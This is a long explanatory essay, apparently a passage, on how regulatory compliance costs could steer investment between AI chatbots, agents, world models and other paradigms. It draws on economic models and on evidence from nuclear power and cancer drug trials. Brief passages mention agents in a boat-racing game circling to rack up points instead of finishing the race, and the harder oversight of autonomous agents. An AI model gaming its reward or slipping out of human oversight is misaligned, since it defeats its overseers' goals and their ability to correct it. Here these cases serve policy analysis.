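# Can regulatory costs steer which AI paradigm wins, and what follows for safety

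## What an AI paradigm is and what a rule can cost

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) require firms that build and sell AI systems to test products, keep records, wait for approvals and sometimes pay damages. The costs fall unevenly. A rule about false or harmful text costs a chatbot company a great deal and the maker of a warehouse robot almost nothing, while a machinery-safety rule mainly burdens the robot maker. Economists use the term directed technical change for the idea that prices, taxes and rules affect which technologies get invented, as well as how many. If the idea holds for AI, laws meant to make one kind of system safer may also influence which kind firms build next.

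Suppose a country makes chatbot companies pay damages when a wrong answer about medicines injures someone who relied on it, but has no comparable rule for a software agent that orders the medicine for the user. A company that could build either product then has a reason to move engineers and money to the agent. Would companies shift enough to matter, and would the public then be less safe? A chatbot's user reads the answer before acting on it, whereas an agent's user may discover a mistake only after the pharmacy has shipped the order.

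### What makes something a paradigm

An AI paradigm is a broad way of building AI systems, with shared methods, investment and expertise. The term extends the idea of a technological paradigm from the economics of innovation, which Dosi first set out in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). *Technology and the Economy* (Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini, 2002) describes a technological paradigm as a body of problem-solving knowledge, much of it tacit, together with engineers' shared sense of how to do things and how to improve them. A paradigm often also supplies a basic design that later versions modify. The paper's example is the aeroplane, on which engineers spent decades improving the same few characteristics, such as speed, range and take-off weight.

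Dosi and his co-authors add that learning is local and cumulative. Engineers tend to find new techniques close to the ones they already use, and today's work builds on yesterday's. An early lead therefore tends to persist, which is called path dependence. In their account, a paradigm shapes the direction of technical change, to a first approximation, "irrespectively of market inducements". If that is right for AI, a cost difference created by regulation will do little to redirect researchers who are already improving one kind of system. It will matter mainly when firms are choosing between kinds of system.

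### The candidates

A chat model answers a person's messages with text, and increasingly with images or sound. It is built on a language model, which learns by predicting words across a very large body of text and which developers then refine with human feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system built around it: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. For regulation, the most important feature of a chat model is that a person usually decides whether to act on its answer.

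Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. When those steps are in ordinary language, people can follow them, and this readable reasoning is also called chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The extra steps use inference compute, the computing power needed to run a finished model rather than train it. Much of the recent gain in AI capability has come from inference compute and later-stage training, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models.

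An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human input at each step. Developers typically make one by giving a model access to tools (a browser, a memory, a computer interface) and writing software that lets it plan and act in a loop. Official bodies have not settled on a definition. *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, counts around ten competing definitions in one OECD report. In the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an "AI agent" may be a single system, while "agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents that work on complex goals for extended periods. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on agents and the law, proposes a definition based on "minimal human intervention once objectives are set". A law that imposes duties on agents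 has to define them, and a firm whose product barely meets the definition can avoid those duties by adding a button that asks the user to confirm actions.

Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot, a drone or a self-driving car. It depends on records that pair a machine's movements with their results. Developers can collect text from the web, but these records are scarce because they come mostly from operating machines. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) therefore expect firms with large fleets to hold a lasting advantage.

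World models are the least familiar candidate. Zhang and colleagues define a world model as a system that builds and maintains a working representation of an environment in order to predict how it will change. It might predict what happens if someone opens a door, for example, whereas a language model predicts what comes next in a text. Some world models generate scenes for people to look at, others simulate physical behaviour for engineers, and others choose actions for a machine. Their advocates include people who built the current paradigm, as Fortune (2026) points out. One is Fei-Fei Li, a co-author of the Stanford brief, whose ImageNet dataset helped start the deep learning boom. Her company, World Labs, raised $1 billion in 2026, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). Two other start-ups each raised slightly more. AMI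 Labs is the company of the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun. At Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, is pursuing a different route, systems that learn wholly by trial, error and reward (reinforcement learning), without imitating human data. These sums are large for young companies but small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are putting into infrastructure for general-purpose AI. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

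The candidate paradigms overlap heavily. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes language models as the dominant "policy cores" of modern agents, the part that decides what to do next. Reasoning models and agents are merging too. According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), early agents relied on outside software to plan and call tools, whereas newer models learn to do both themselves; OpenAI's o3, for example, learned when to use a tool as part of its reasoning. Vision-language models, which combine images with text, extend the same approach to robots.

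Because of this overlap, "winning" can only mean that a paradigm takes the larger share of investment and becomes what others build on. The overlap also means that steering can happen at two levels. Moving money from a chatbot to an agent running on the same language model changes the product but keeps most of the underlying research, while moving it from language models to Silver's kind of system changes the foundation. A modest cost difference might plausibly cause the first shift. The second requires firms to give up accumulated expertise, which path dependence makes expensive.

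### Kinds of compliance cost

Compliance cost is everything a rule costs a firm: paperwork, testing, redesign, delay, expected legal damages and uncertainty. If a city requires a new café to install a fire-safe kitchen hood, the hood is a fixed cost, the same however many meals the café serves. A levy on disposable cups is a per-use cost. Delay costs the owner rent on an empty room if the licence takes five months to arrive. Expected damages are the chance of a payout multiplied by its size, so if one cup in a million scalds a customer and leads to a $500,000 award, each cup carries an expected cost of 50 cents. Uncertainty makes the owner put off buying pavement tables while the council debates whether to allow them. A ban on raw milk removes it from the menu, however much customers would pay for it.

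Three of these add up to a simple sum. For a firm whose system handles N tasks a year, the yearly cost per task is

F/N + v + p × D

where F is the fixed cost, v the per-use cost, p the chance that one task leads to a payout and D the size of the payout. Take a testing requirement that costs any developer $20 million a year (an invented figure). A chatbot that gives ten billion answers a year bears a fifth of a cent per answer. A new agent company that completes ten million tasks bears $2 per task, a thousand times as much. A fixed cost that applies equally to everyone therefore tends to protect whichever paradigm already has the users. Expected damages need not follow that pattern, because they depend on what each task can break. An agent that moves money may have a far larger D than a chatbot that talks about it.

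Delay, uncertainty and bans are harder to include in the sum. Delay postpones revenue while competitors catch up. Uncertainty keeps a firm from estimating p or D, so investors may ask for a higher return or wait. One rule can also raise one cost and lower another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the request of the state's governor, acknowledges that reporting duties may slow progress and that firms operating in several jurisdictions can face duplicate burdens. It also argues that firms that follow industry-wide disclosure standards, with outside verification, could face less liability than if courts settled everything after the harm. Some advocates want AI firms to face higher costs. The forum post *Legal Assistance for Victims of AI* proposes a charity that would help injured people sue, partly to make AI a less attractive investment.

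### What triggers a rule

Which paradigm bears a cost depends on what sets the duty off.

| Trigger | Example of a duty | Systems it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Permission for training data; extra testing above a training-compute threshold | Every system made with those inputs |
| Model | Licensing for any model that scores above a set mark | Every product that runs on that model |
| Company | Public reporting above a revenue line | All AI products of a large firm, none of a small one |
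| Use | Human review of hiring or lending decisions | Any system in that field |
| Output | Liability for false or harmful text, images or advice | Chat models above all; agents when they write |
| Action | Human approval before a payment; crash standards for a vehicle | Agents and embodied AI |

A chatbot and an agent that run on the same model, come from the same firm and serve the same field are subject to nearly identical duties under the first four triggers. Only the last two distinguish between them. The tilt in the medicine example therefore requires heavy rules on output and light rules on action. Output-focused rules may also apply to part of the agent's work, since agents send messages and write documents.

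Rules based on inputs can still treat other paradigms differently. A training-compute threshold imposes extra legal duties when training uses more than a set number of computing operations. It does not count inference compute, so a developer that improves its model by letting it reason for longer can stay below the threshold. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, lists this among the reasons such thresholds may become obsolete, along with distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs at low cost. The commentary still favours thresholds on compute, alongside other measures, over thresholds on the developer. The California expert group leaned the same way. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports its warning that company-level criteria such as headcount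 could miss important developers. California's statute uses both kinds of threshold, with the "large frontier developer" category starting at $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

Model triggers are easy to set badly. In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed licences for frontier AI, and one of its criteria was a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. In the discussion under *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* (2023), critics objected that dozens of adapted versions of Llama 2, a freely downloadable model, already scored higher and posed no serious danger. The group said it had deliberately set the threshold well before the point of catastrophe, but it changed a separate criterion on the size of the training data.

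In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) accept that compute and model size are easy to measure but consider them poor proxies for most harms, and recommend rules on uses and their effects. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about world models. Models that draw scenes, simulate physics and plan actions are blending into one another, so firms will outgrow or game a threshold written for any one type. Legal definitions also become outdated. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces how official meanings of "AI model" have shifted with the dominant technology, which leaves older definitions a poor fit for general-purpose models.

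### Two claims that can come apart

The worry about chatbots and agents consists of two claims. The direction claim is that differences in compliance cost change which AI paradigm firms invest in. The safety claim is that the paradigm firms move to is harder to oversee. Oversight here means people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time.

Either claim can be true without the other. A liability rule might shift investment to agents, and those agents might turn out to be easy to supervise because they keep complete logs and ask before spending money. Or agents might be harder to supervise, but firms might build them even without the rule because customers will pay to have work done. In that case the rule on chatbots did not cause the problem, and repealing it would not help. The claim about direction needs evidence such as investment records, patents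 and the histories of other regulated industries, while the claim about safety needs experiments on whether people can catch a system's mistakes in time.

The direction claim and the safety claim both appear in the 2023 discussion of the licensing proposal. One participant feared that a ban on language models would leave the world with reinforcement-learning agents and without the safer systems that could have helped guard against them. Another agreed that this kind of thing could happen, but thought the proposed rules would burden reinforcement-learning agents too. That reply disputes the direction claim but not the safety claim.

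Researchers also disagree about whether changing paradigms would make AI safer, and the answer depends on what firms move from and to. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that language models may be the safer route because they absorb roughly normal human values from human writing. A system that learns only from reward lacks that starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Marblestone's comparison is a reason to worry about abandoning language models, but it is little help in judging a move from a chatbot to an agent that uses the same model. For that move, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that agents pose heightened risks because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm.

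Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a more favourable view of such agents in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued that publishing what they can and cannot do reduces risk, even if it attracts more investment to them. One reply to the post disputed that better language model agents are good for safety. Its writer expected developers to rely increasingly on end-to-end reinforcement learning and doubted that agents would keep breaking tasks into steps people can follow. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes that today's agents mostly reason in natural language and act one step at a time at roughly human speed, and warns against expecting either to last.

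## How a cost difference changes what firms develop

The claim that regulatory costs can steer AI development depends on firms working harder on one product when a rule makes another less profitable. In economists' models, the size of this effect varies a great deal, and sometimes the effect is the opposite of what the rule-maker wanted.

### An old product and a possible new one

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, a chapter on liability and AI, consider a firm that sells one technology and has to decide how hard to work on another. Two numbers describe each technology. The profit the firm expects from it, before legal costs, is b. The probability that it injures someone is r. Each injury costs the firm H on average, a figure that combines the chance of a lawsuit with the cost of fighting or losing one. H stays above zero even for a fully insured firm, because lawsuits take up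 employees' time and damage reputations. The expected profit from a technology is therefore

b − r × H

Call the current technology O, for old, and the possible replacement N, for new. The firm chooses an effort level x, which is also the probability that its research succeeds, and pays a research cost of x²/2. Each extra bit of certainty costs more than the last: raising the odds from 0.1 to 0.2 costs 0.015, while raising them from 0.8 to 0.9 costs 0.085. If the research succeeds, the firm sells N. If it fails, the firm goes on selling O. Its expected payoff is

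x × (profit from N) + (1 − x) × (profit from O) − x²/2

A small increase in x gains the firm the difference between the two profits and costs it x. The firm stops where the gain equals the cost, so the best effort level is

x* = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN) × H

The first bracket is the improvement in profit before legal costs. The second is the reduction in injuries, which H converts into money. A higher H increases effort when the new technology is safer than the old one and reduces it when the new technology is riskier, because the second bracket is then negative. In theory, then, the common complaint that liability discourages innovation holds only for riskier technologies, and Galasso and Luo found evidence of both effects in their studies of medical patents.

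A firm gives up on a riskier technology only if the extra legal cost, (rN − rO) × H, is at least as large as the extra profit, bN − bO. If the new product is far more profitable, a moderate rise in H reduces the effort the firm puts into it but does not change the decision to build it. So a rule can change whether a product gets built only if its profits were already close to the alternative's.

### A charge on chat alone

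Galasso and Luo apply the same H to both technologies. The worry about chatbots and agents concerns rules that charge one more than the other, so the formula needs a separate H for each:

x* = (bN − bO) + (rO × HO − rN × HN)

This extension is not in their chapter, and its numbers are invented. The old product is a chatbot with b = 0.4 and r = 0.1, and the new one is an agent with b = 0.5 and r = 0.2. The agent earns a little more and injures people twice as often. The last column shows the same calculation for a much more profitable agent, with b = 0.9.

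| Rule | Effort on the agent (b = 0.5) | Effort on the agent (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| H = 0.5 on both products | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| H = 1 on chat only | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| H = 1 on the agent only | 0 (the sum is negative) | 0.30 |

A chat-only rule doubles effort on the modest agent and raises effort on the lucrative one by a fifth. The absolute increase is 0.10 in both columns, because that is the cost the rule adds to the chatbot. The proportions differ because five-sixths of the work on the lucrative agent would have happened without the rule, compared with half for the modest one. If firms invested heavily in a lucrative agent after a chat rule, it would therefore be wrong to attribute most of that investment to the rule.

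Equal liability halves effort on the modest agent, because the agent causes more injuries. Agents may also face heavier liability. Galasso and Luo expect liability to shift from users to producers as products become more autonomous, because users can take fewer precautions. A chatbot company can argue that the customer should have checked the answer, but an agent's maker will find that harder to argue if the agent has already sent the money.

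The result also assumes that the agent replaces the chatbot. If the firm can sell both, success adds the agent's profit to the chatbot's, and the best effort level becomes bN − rN × HN. For the modest agent with no liability of its own, that is 0.5 whether or not a rule imposes a cost on the chatbot. Real companies fall between these cases, because some customers who buy an agent stop paying for a chatbot, and the two products compete for the same engineers and chips. The more the products compete, the closer the firm comes to the numbers in the table.

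### When nobody knows which path is harmful

The firm in this model knows how often each product will injure someone, but no one knows this for a new AI paradigm. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models this uncertainty with two technological paths, A and B. Each can serve every industry, though some industries suit A better and others B. A fixed pool of scientists divides itself between the paths in each of two periods, and a success raises a path's quality by one step. Either path may turn out to be harmful, and the initial chance is the same for both and no higher than one half.

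In the main version of the model, people learn about harm only by using a technology, and the more industries use it, the more likely they are to discover any harm. Suppose the initial chance that path A is harmful is 40%. If half of all industries use it for a period and nothing goes wrong, the chance falls to 25%. If all of them use it without trouble, the chance falls to zero. If nobody uses it, the chance stays at 40%, however long everyone waits.

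Without intervention, the scientists split evenly between A and B at first. If only A succeeds in the first period, most of them move to A in the second, because a better version of A will sell whether or not B catches up. They ignore that this crowding lowers the chance of progress on B by more than it raises the chance of progress on A. As a result, too many of them work on A, even when neither path does any harm.

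Gans finds that when experience has shown path A to be harmful, a government should sometimes move research toward A rather than toward the alternative, path B. He calls this doubling down. Suppose each step of quality is worth 1 and the harm costs 1.25. Path A has made one step, so it is worth 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, and people should stop using it. A second step would make it worth 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. Path B has made no steps and nobody has tried it. If its chance of harm is 30%, its first step would be worth 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 on average, which is less than 0.75, so most scientists should keep working on A. If the chance is 10%, B's first step is worth 0.875 and most should work on B. With these numbers, most research should go to A when B's chance of harm is above 20% and to B when it is below.

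That result assumes that the damage is larger than one step of progress but smaller than two, so that a better version can outweigh it, and that the damage stays the same size as the technology improves. Gans also considers harm that grows in proportion to quality. In that case the argument for doubling down fails, because a technology is worth using either at every level of quality or at none. This case may describe agents better, since an agent that can do more can also break more.

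He then ranks four policies for a path that experience has shown to be harmful. A ban on further research does worst, because firms go on using the existing harmful version. A ban on use does better. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as that ban, because it still allows an improved version that is worth its cost. Liability after the event does at least as well as the tax.

Liability beats the tax for a reason that applies directly to chat and agents. Gans assumes that a government can tax a path only once it has evidence of harm. When A's harm is known and B's is not, the government taxes only A. Users of B pay nothing for damage they may be causing, so B attracts too much use and research. Moving some scientists back to A would then make society better off, and a lower tax on A might too. If A is chatbots and B is agents, this is the feared tilt, in which lawmakers write rules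 about the harms they have already seen and the less familiar product escapes. Under liability, a firm that adopts B expects to pay if B does damage, and takes that cost into account in advance. Liability has this advantage only if it covers both paths, because a liability rule for chat alone would have the same flaw as the tax.

### When firms cannot pay, or harm cannot be undone

Liability influences a firm's choices only up to the amount the firm can pay. A start-up worth $10 million might have an agent with a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 million, but the expected payout is at most $10,000 because the company can't pay more than it is worth. Gans models a version of this by capping the penalty at what the technology earns. Under that cap, liability still does at least as well as the tax, but firms adopt the uncertain path too readily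 when its earnings are too small to cover the damage.

Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011), in *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, compare no regulation, fines after harm, and two kinds of advance approval: a lenient one that permits anything tests have not shown to be harmful, and a strict one that permits only what tests have shown to be beneficial. If fines can be as large as necessary, approval is never the best choice, because a regulator can adjust a fine to the danger but can only grant or refuse approval. If fines are capped, firms may still take the most harmful actions, because those are also the most profitable and firms risk no more than the maximum fine. Strict approval then becomes the best policy once harm is likely enough. They also note that fines and both kinds of approval, though aimed at dangerous inventions, discourage harmless ones too, because a firm decides on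 its research before it knows whether the result will be dangerous.

Very large harm also weakens the case for liability. If the damage exceeds two steps of progress, no improvement within Gans's model can offset it, and he accepts that this strengthens the case for bans.

Irreversible harm undermines a different assumption of the model, that industries can learn from first-period use whether to keep a technology and then drop it at no cost. If the damage is permanent, dropping the technology after the first period cannot undo it. Gans leaves a full treatment of irreversible harm to later work. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit them.

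Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious answer from a different starting point, in which society learns about the risks as time passes. They find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The disagreement is about whether people can learn about a technology's harms without using it. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, a pause is useful if people learn something from waiting. Developers can test agents in simulated offices and markets before release, so some learning without use is clearly possible, but it is unclear how much of what goes wrong in real use such tests would catch.

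### Why an early lead lasts

Scientists in Gans's model can change paths freely between periods, and the leader still attracts most of them. The pull is stronger when each generation of research builds on the last. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, set out the standard account, using clean and dirty energy. Each researcher chooses which of the two to improve and compares the expected profits. The profit from clean research, relative to dirty, is a product of four ratios:

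(odds of success) × (price effect) × (market-size effect) × (productivity effect)

The odds of success depend on how hard each field is. The price effect favours the more expensive kind of energy, usually the less advanced one, because an improvement there sells for more. The market-size effect favours the sector that employs more people, because more workers will use the new machines. The productivity effect favours the more advanced sector, because a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one.

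Which effect is stronger depends on how easily buyers can swap one kind of energy for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the relative quantities people buy when relative prices change by 1%. Research flows to the more advanced sector if the elasticity is above 1, meaning the two kinds are substitutes, and to the less advanced one if it is below 1, meaning buyers need some of each. With an elasticity of 4, and machines accounting for a third of production costs, the relative profit from research is roughly the square of the relative productivity. If clean technology is half as productive as dirty, clean research is about a quarter as profitable, so a government has to roughly quadruple the profits from clean research to redirect researchers. If it waits until clean technology is only a third as productive, it has to multiply them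 by about nine.

The intervention can be temporary. Once clean technology has pulled ahead, the same forces that kept researchers in the dirty sector keep them in the clean one, and the subsidy can end. Acemoglu and colleagues add that if clean and dirty technologies are weaker substitutes, research still moves but dirty production keeps growing, so the policy has to be permanent.

There is evidence that firms behave this way. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work showing that innovation in air conditioners mostly made them cheaper while energy prices were stable, and made them more efficient after oil prices rose. Their later review, *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* (2023), reports path dependence in firms' choices between green and dirty research. In his lecture *Green Innovation* (2024), Hémous describes a growing body of evidence that the direction of innovation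 responds to policy. This is more hopeful for regulators than the view of Dosi and his co-authors that paradigms develop largely regardless of market incentives, though in both accounts a small push against an established leader achieves little.

The account assumes that progress in dirty energy does nothing for clean energy, and how well it applies to AI depends on whether the same is true between kinds of AI. Chatbots and agents built on the same language model do share progress, so a firm that a rule pushed from one to the other could move back if the rule changed. The assumption is much closer to true between language models and systems that learn only from reward. A small charge on language models would probably not draw firms to those systems, but a large one, kept in place long enough for them to catch up, might shift development to them permanently.

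### The reactor that won

Light-water nuclear reactors are the usual example of a technology that kept its lead after the original reasons for it had gone. They use ordinary water for cooling, while heavy-water reactors use water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. According to Gans, heavy-water designs at first had lower running costs and were probably safer. But the United States chose light water for its nuclear submarines, and private companies then built civilian power stations on the same design. Canada was the exception and stayed with heavy water. By the time people worried seriously about safety, light-water reactors were widespread and the other designs had fallen far behind.

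*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that light water reactors came to dominate largely because they were adopted early and developed heavily, although many considered them inferior. *Pressuring light water*, a later trade-press article in Nuclear Engineering International, also says the choice was not obvious. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

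Government money was behind much of this. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about a fifth of all federal research spending just after the war, and spent around 40% of its research budget on power reactors. The Price-Anderson Act also protected reactor owners from accident claims. The Department estimates that this protection, through 2005, was worth at least as much as the Commission's civilian reactor research budget from 1954 to 1972, though it calls the figure highly uncertain.

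Cheap liability protection therefore helped nuclear power compete with coal and gas, but it gave light water reactors no edge over heavy water reactors, since both could have the protection. A military order determined which design won. For AI, the case is good evidence that an early advantage can last for decades, but weak evidence that compliance costs create that advantage.

### When a rule on one firm lets another cut safety

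In all these models, the firm that bears the cost also makes the choice that matters. But often one firm trains a general AI model and another adapts it for hospitals, law offices or shops. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies what happens when a rule applies only to the second firm.

In the game, a regulator first announces a minimum safety level. The general developer then brings the model to some level of safety, which the specialist can raise further. The two firms share the product's revenue, which increases with its final safety. Each pays for the safety it adds, and the cost rises with the square of the amount. Either firm may walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

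In the paper's simplest example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. Suppose the two firms split the revenue evenly. With no rule, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 minus a cost of 0.0625, or 0.1875. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the market already provides. Because the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless, the developer adds nothing and still collects half the revenue, 0.245. The specialist spends 0.240 to earn 0.245, so it barely makes a profit. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

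That loss is tiny, but some lower floors reduce safety more. With these numbers, the developer starts to free-ride once the floor passes 0.375, so a floor just above that level cuts safety by a quarter. Floors below 0.375 change nothing. Floors above 0.5 raise safety, until the product stops being worth making at about 2. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this game there is always some floor below the market level that reduces safety, provided each firm gets some share of the revenue. A later version of the paper extends the result to products that compete on performance as well as safety, as long as the firms would have invested in both without a rule.

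Setting safety requirements for both firms solves the problem. If the developer must bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist must then bring it to 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.25. Safety doubles, and both firms earn more than they would without a rule. They could not have reached this outcome by agreement, because the developer knows that once it had done its part, the specialist would gain by doing less.

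Laufer and colleagues don't analyze rules that differ between fields, such as a safety floor for chat products and none for agents, but their formulas extend easily to that case. Suppose one developer supplies both a chat company and an agent company, with the same costs and even splits as before. Without a rule, the developer adds 0.5 because its work now earns revenue from two products. Each company adds 0.25, so both products reach 0.75. If a regulator then sets a floor of 0.74 for chat, the developer cuts its contribution to 0.25 and leaves the chat company to make up the difference. The agent company has no floor to meet and still adds 0.25, so the agent's safety drops from 0.75 to 0.5. A much stricter chat floor of 1 improves the chatbot, but the agent's safety still falls to about 0.54. In both cases, agents become less safe even though no company has shifted investment towards them.

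The example exaggerates because it treats the underlying model's safety as a single quantity that both products inherit, and because it leaves out rival developers that the agent company could turn to. In practice, some safety work is specific to one product. Teaching a model to resist malicious instructions hidden in a web page, for example, matters far more to an agent. Still, the remedy is the same as in the original game. If the regulator also requires the developer to reach 0.5 before it supplies anyone, both products return to 0.75.

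## Medicines: when a rule treats two kinds of product differently

In most industries it is hard to tell whether legal costs redirect research, because firms rarely publish which projects they decided against. Medicine has better records. Public registries list clinical trials (tests of a treatment on patients) and say which patients may enrol, and patent offices sort medical inventions into narrow classes. Economists can therefore count projects of two kinds and see how the numbers change when a rule raises costs more for one kind than the other.

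### A patent clock that runs during the trial

A US patent lasts 20 years from filing. Drug companies file before they test a drug on people, because a rival might otherwise patent it first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, usually expects the maker of a cancer drug to show that patients live longer with it. This takes longer to show when patients already live a long time without the drug.

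Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. The trial in men whose cancer had spread took 3 years, while the one in men whose cancer had not spread took 18. If a company had filed its patent on the first day of each trial, it would have had 17 years of protected sales after the shorter trial and 2 after the longer one. A 1984 law restores some of the lost time, up to five years. A biotechnology company paid for the 3-year trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the 18-year one.

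Neither patent law nor the FDA's standard of proof singles out early cancers, yet together they make early cancers much less profitable to study. Budish and colleagues measure the firm's incentive as the number of years of protected sales it can expect, with later years counting for less:

p × (d^c − d^T) / (1 − d)

Here p is the chance that the drug succeeds, c the number of years between patent and first sale, T the length of the patent, and d the value to the firm today of a dollar it will earn next year. The formula for society is p × s^c / (1 − s), with no cut-off at T because patients still benefit after the patent expires. In it, s is the value to society today of a dollar next year, which is higher than d because society is more patient. For a drug that is certain to work, with invented values of d = 0.90 and s = 0.95, lengthening the trial from 3 years to 18 cuts society's figure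 from 17.1 to 7.9, a little over half, and the firm's from 6.1 to 0.3, about 95%. The expiring patent and the firm's impatience both contribute to the firm's larger loss, and the study does not establish which matters more.

To find out whether firms act on this incentive, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patient survival records. They divided patients into 201 groups by cancer type and stage (how far the cancer had spread). Even the totals by stage show the pattern this incentive would produce.

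| Patients in the trial | Five-year survival | Trials, 1973–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned | Very poor | 17,679 |
| Spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| No cancer yet (prevention) | – | About 500 |

Across the 201 groups, a 10-percentage-point higher five-year survival rate is associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The association is slightly stronger after adjusting for the number of patients.

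The same pattern could also arise because early cancers may be scientifically harder to treat, or because people may pay more for drugs when death is close. Blood cancers help test these explanations because the FDA has long accepted blood cell counts and bone marrow measurements as proof that a drug for leukaemia or lymphoma works. These early measurements, called surrogate endpoints, stand in for survival, so a trial can finish quickly however long the patients live. Among blood cancers, trials do not become rarer as survival improves, and there are 112% more trials than for other cancers with the same survival rate. Among patients who die quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers have similar numbers of trials, so blood cancers do not seem to be easier to study in general. Budish and colleagues use this comparison to make a rough estimate that cutting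 the wait by one year raises research by 7% to 23%.

They also compared private trials with publicly funded ones. Public funders like quick results too, but they have no patent to lose. A 10-point rise in survival goes with 8.6% fewer public trials, and the drop in private trials is a further 4.4% on top of that. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were public. About half the trials in the registry name no sponsor, so the private and public totals are less reliable than the difference in how steeply the two decline as survival rises.

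Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer waits. They value the loss at about $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion. A surrogate that speeds up trials helps only if it tracks what patients care about. In prostate cancer, a drug might lower PSA, a protein that tends to rise with the disease, without helping anyone live longer. The surrogates used in blood cancer seem to have been good ones, since survival improved more where they had shortened the trials. Some researchers are still uneasy about them. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* reports that only 12% of the blood cancer trials it reviewed used overall survival as the main measure, compared with 35% for solid tumours.

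### Nine years for pills, thirteen for biologics

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 explicitly treats two kinds of medicine differently. It allows Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, to negotiate the prices of expensive drugs that have no generic competitor. Small-molecule drugs, which are chemically made and usually come as pills, can face a negotiated price 9 years after approval. Biologics, which are larger molecules made in living cells and usually given by injection, can face one after 13 years. Opponents call this four-year gap the "pill penalty". Drugs with $200 million or less in annual Medicare sales are exempt from negotiation.

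How much the gap costs a firm depends on when it makes its decision. *CMS Sets Negotiated Prices for 13 More Medicare Drugs for 2028* (McCrear, 2026) reports a government estimate that negotiation will save 45% on the latest group of drugs. If a drug would earn $1 billion a year from Medicare for 14 years after approval, a 45% cut would cost a pill $450 million in each of years 10 to 13, or $1.8 billion in total, that a biologic would keep. But a company choosing its project eight years before approval, and discounting future money at 10% a year, would value that loss at about $280 million, roughly 8% of the drug's discounted Medicare sales.

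The gap matters more to a company that already sells the drug and wants to test it for a second disease. If that trial starts five years after approval and takes three years, the company can sell the drug for the new use at full price for one year if it is a pill and for five if it is a biologic. A shift should therefore appear first in trials of approved drugs.

Zheng, Patterson and Campbell (2025), in *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act on small molecule vs biologic*, counted company-sponsored cancer trials of approved drugs from July 2014 to August 2024. After the Act, the monthly number fell by 45.3% for small molecules and 32.5% for biologics, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Postapproval Cancer Trials Fell After Inflation Reduction Act*. All three researchers worked for the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research body that drug companies fund. In an update, the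 National Pharmaceutical Council (2026) put the falls at 40.7% and 36.3%, which shrinks the difference from about 13 percentage points to about 4.

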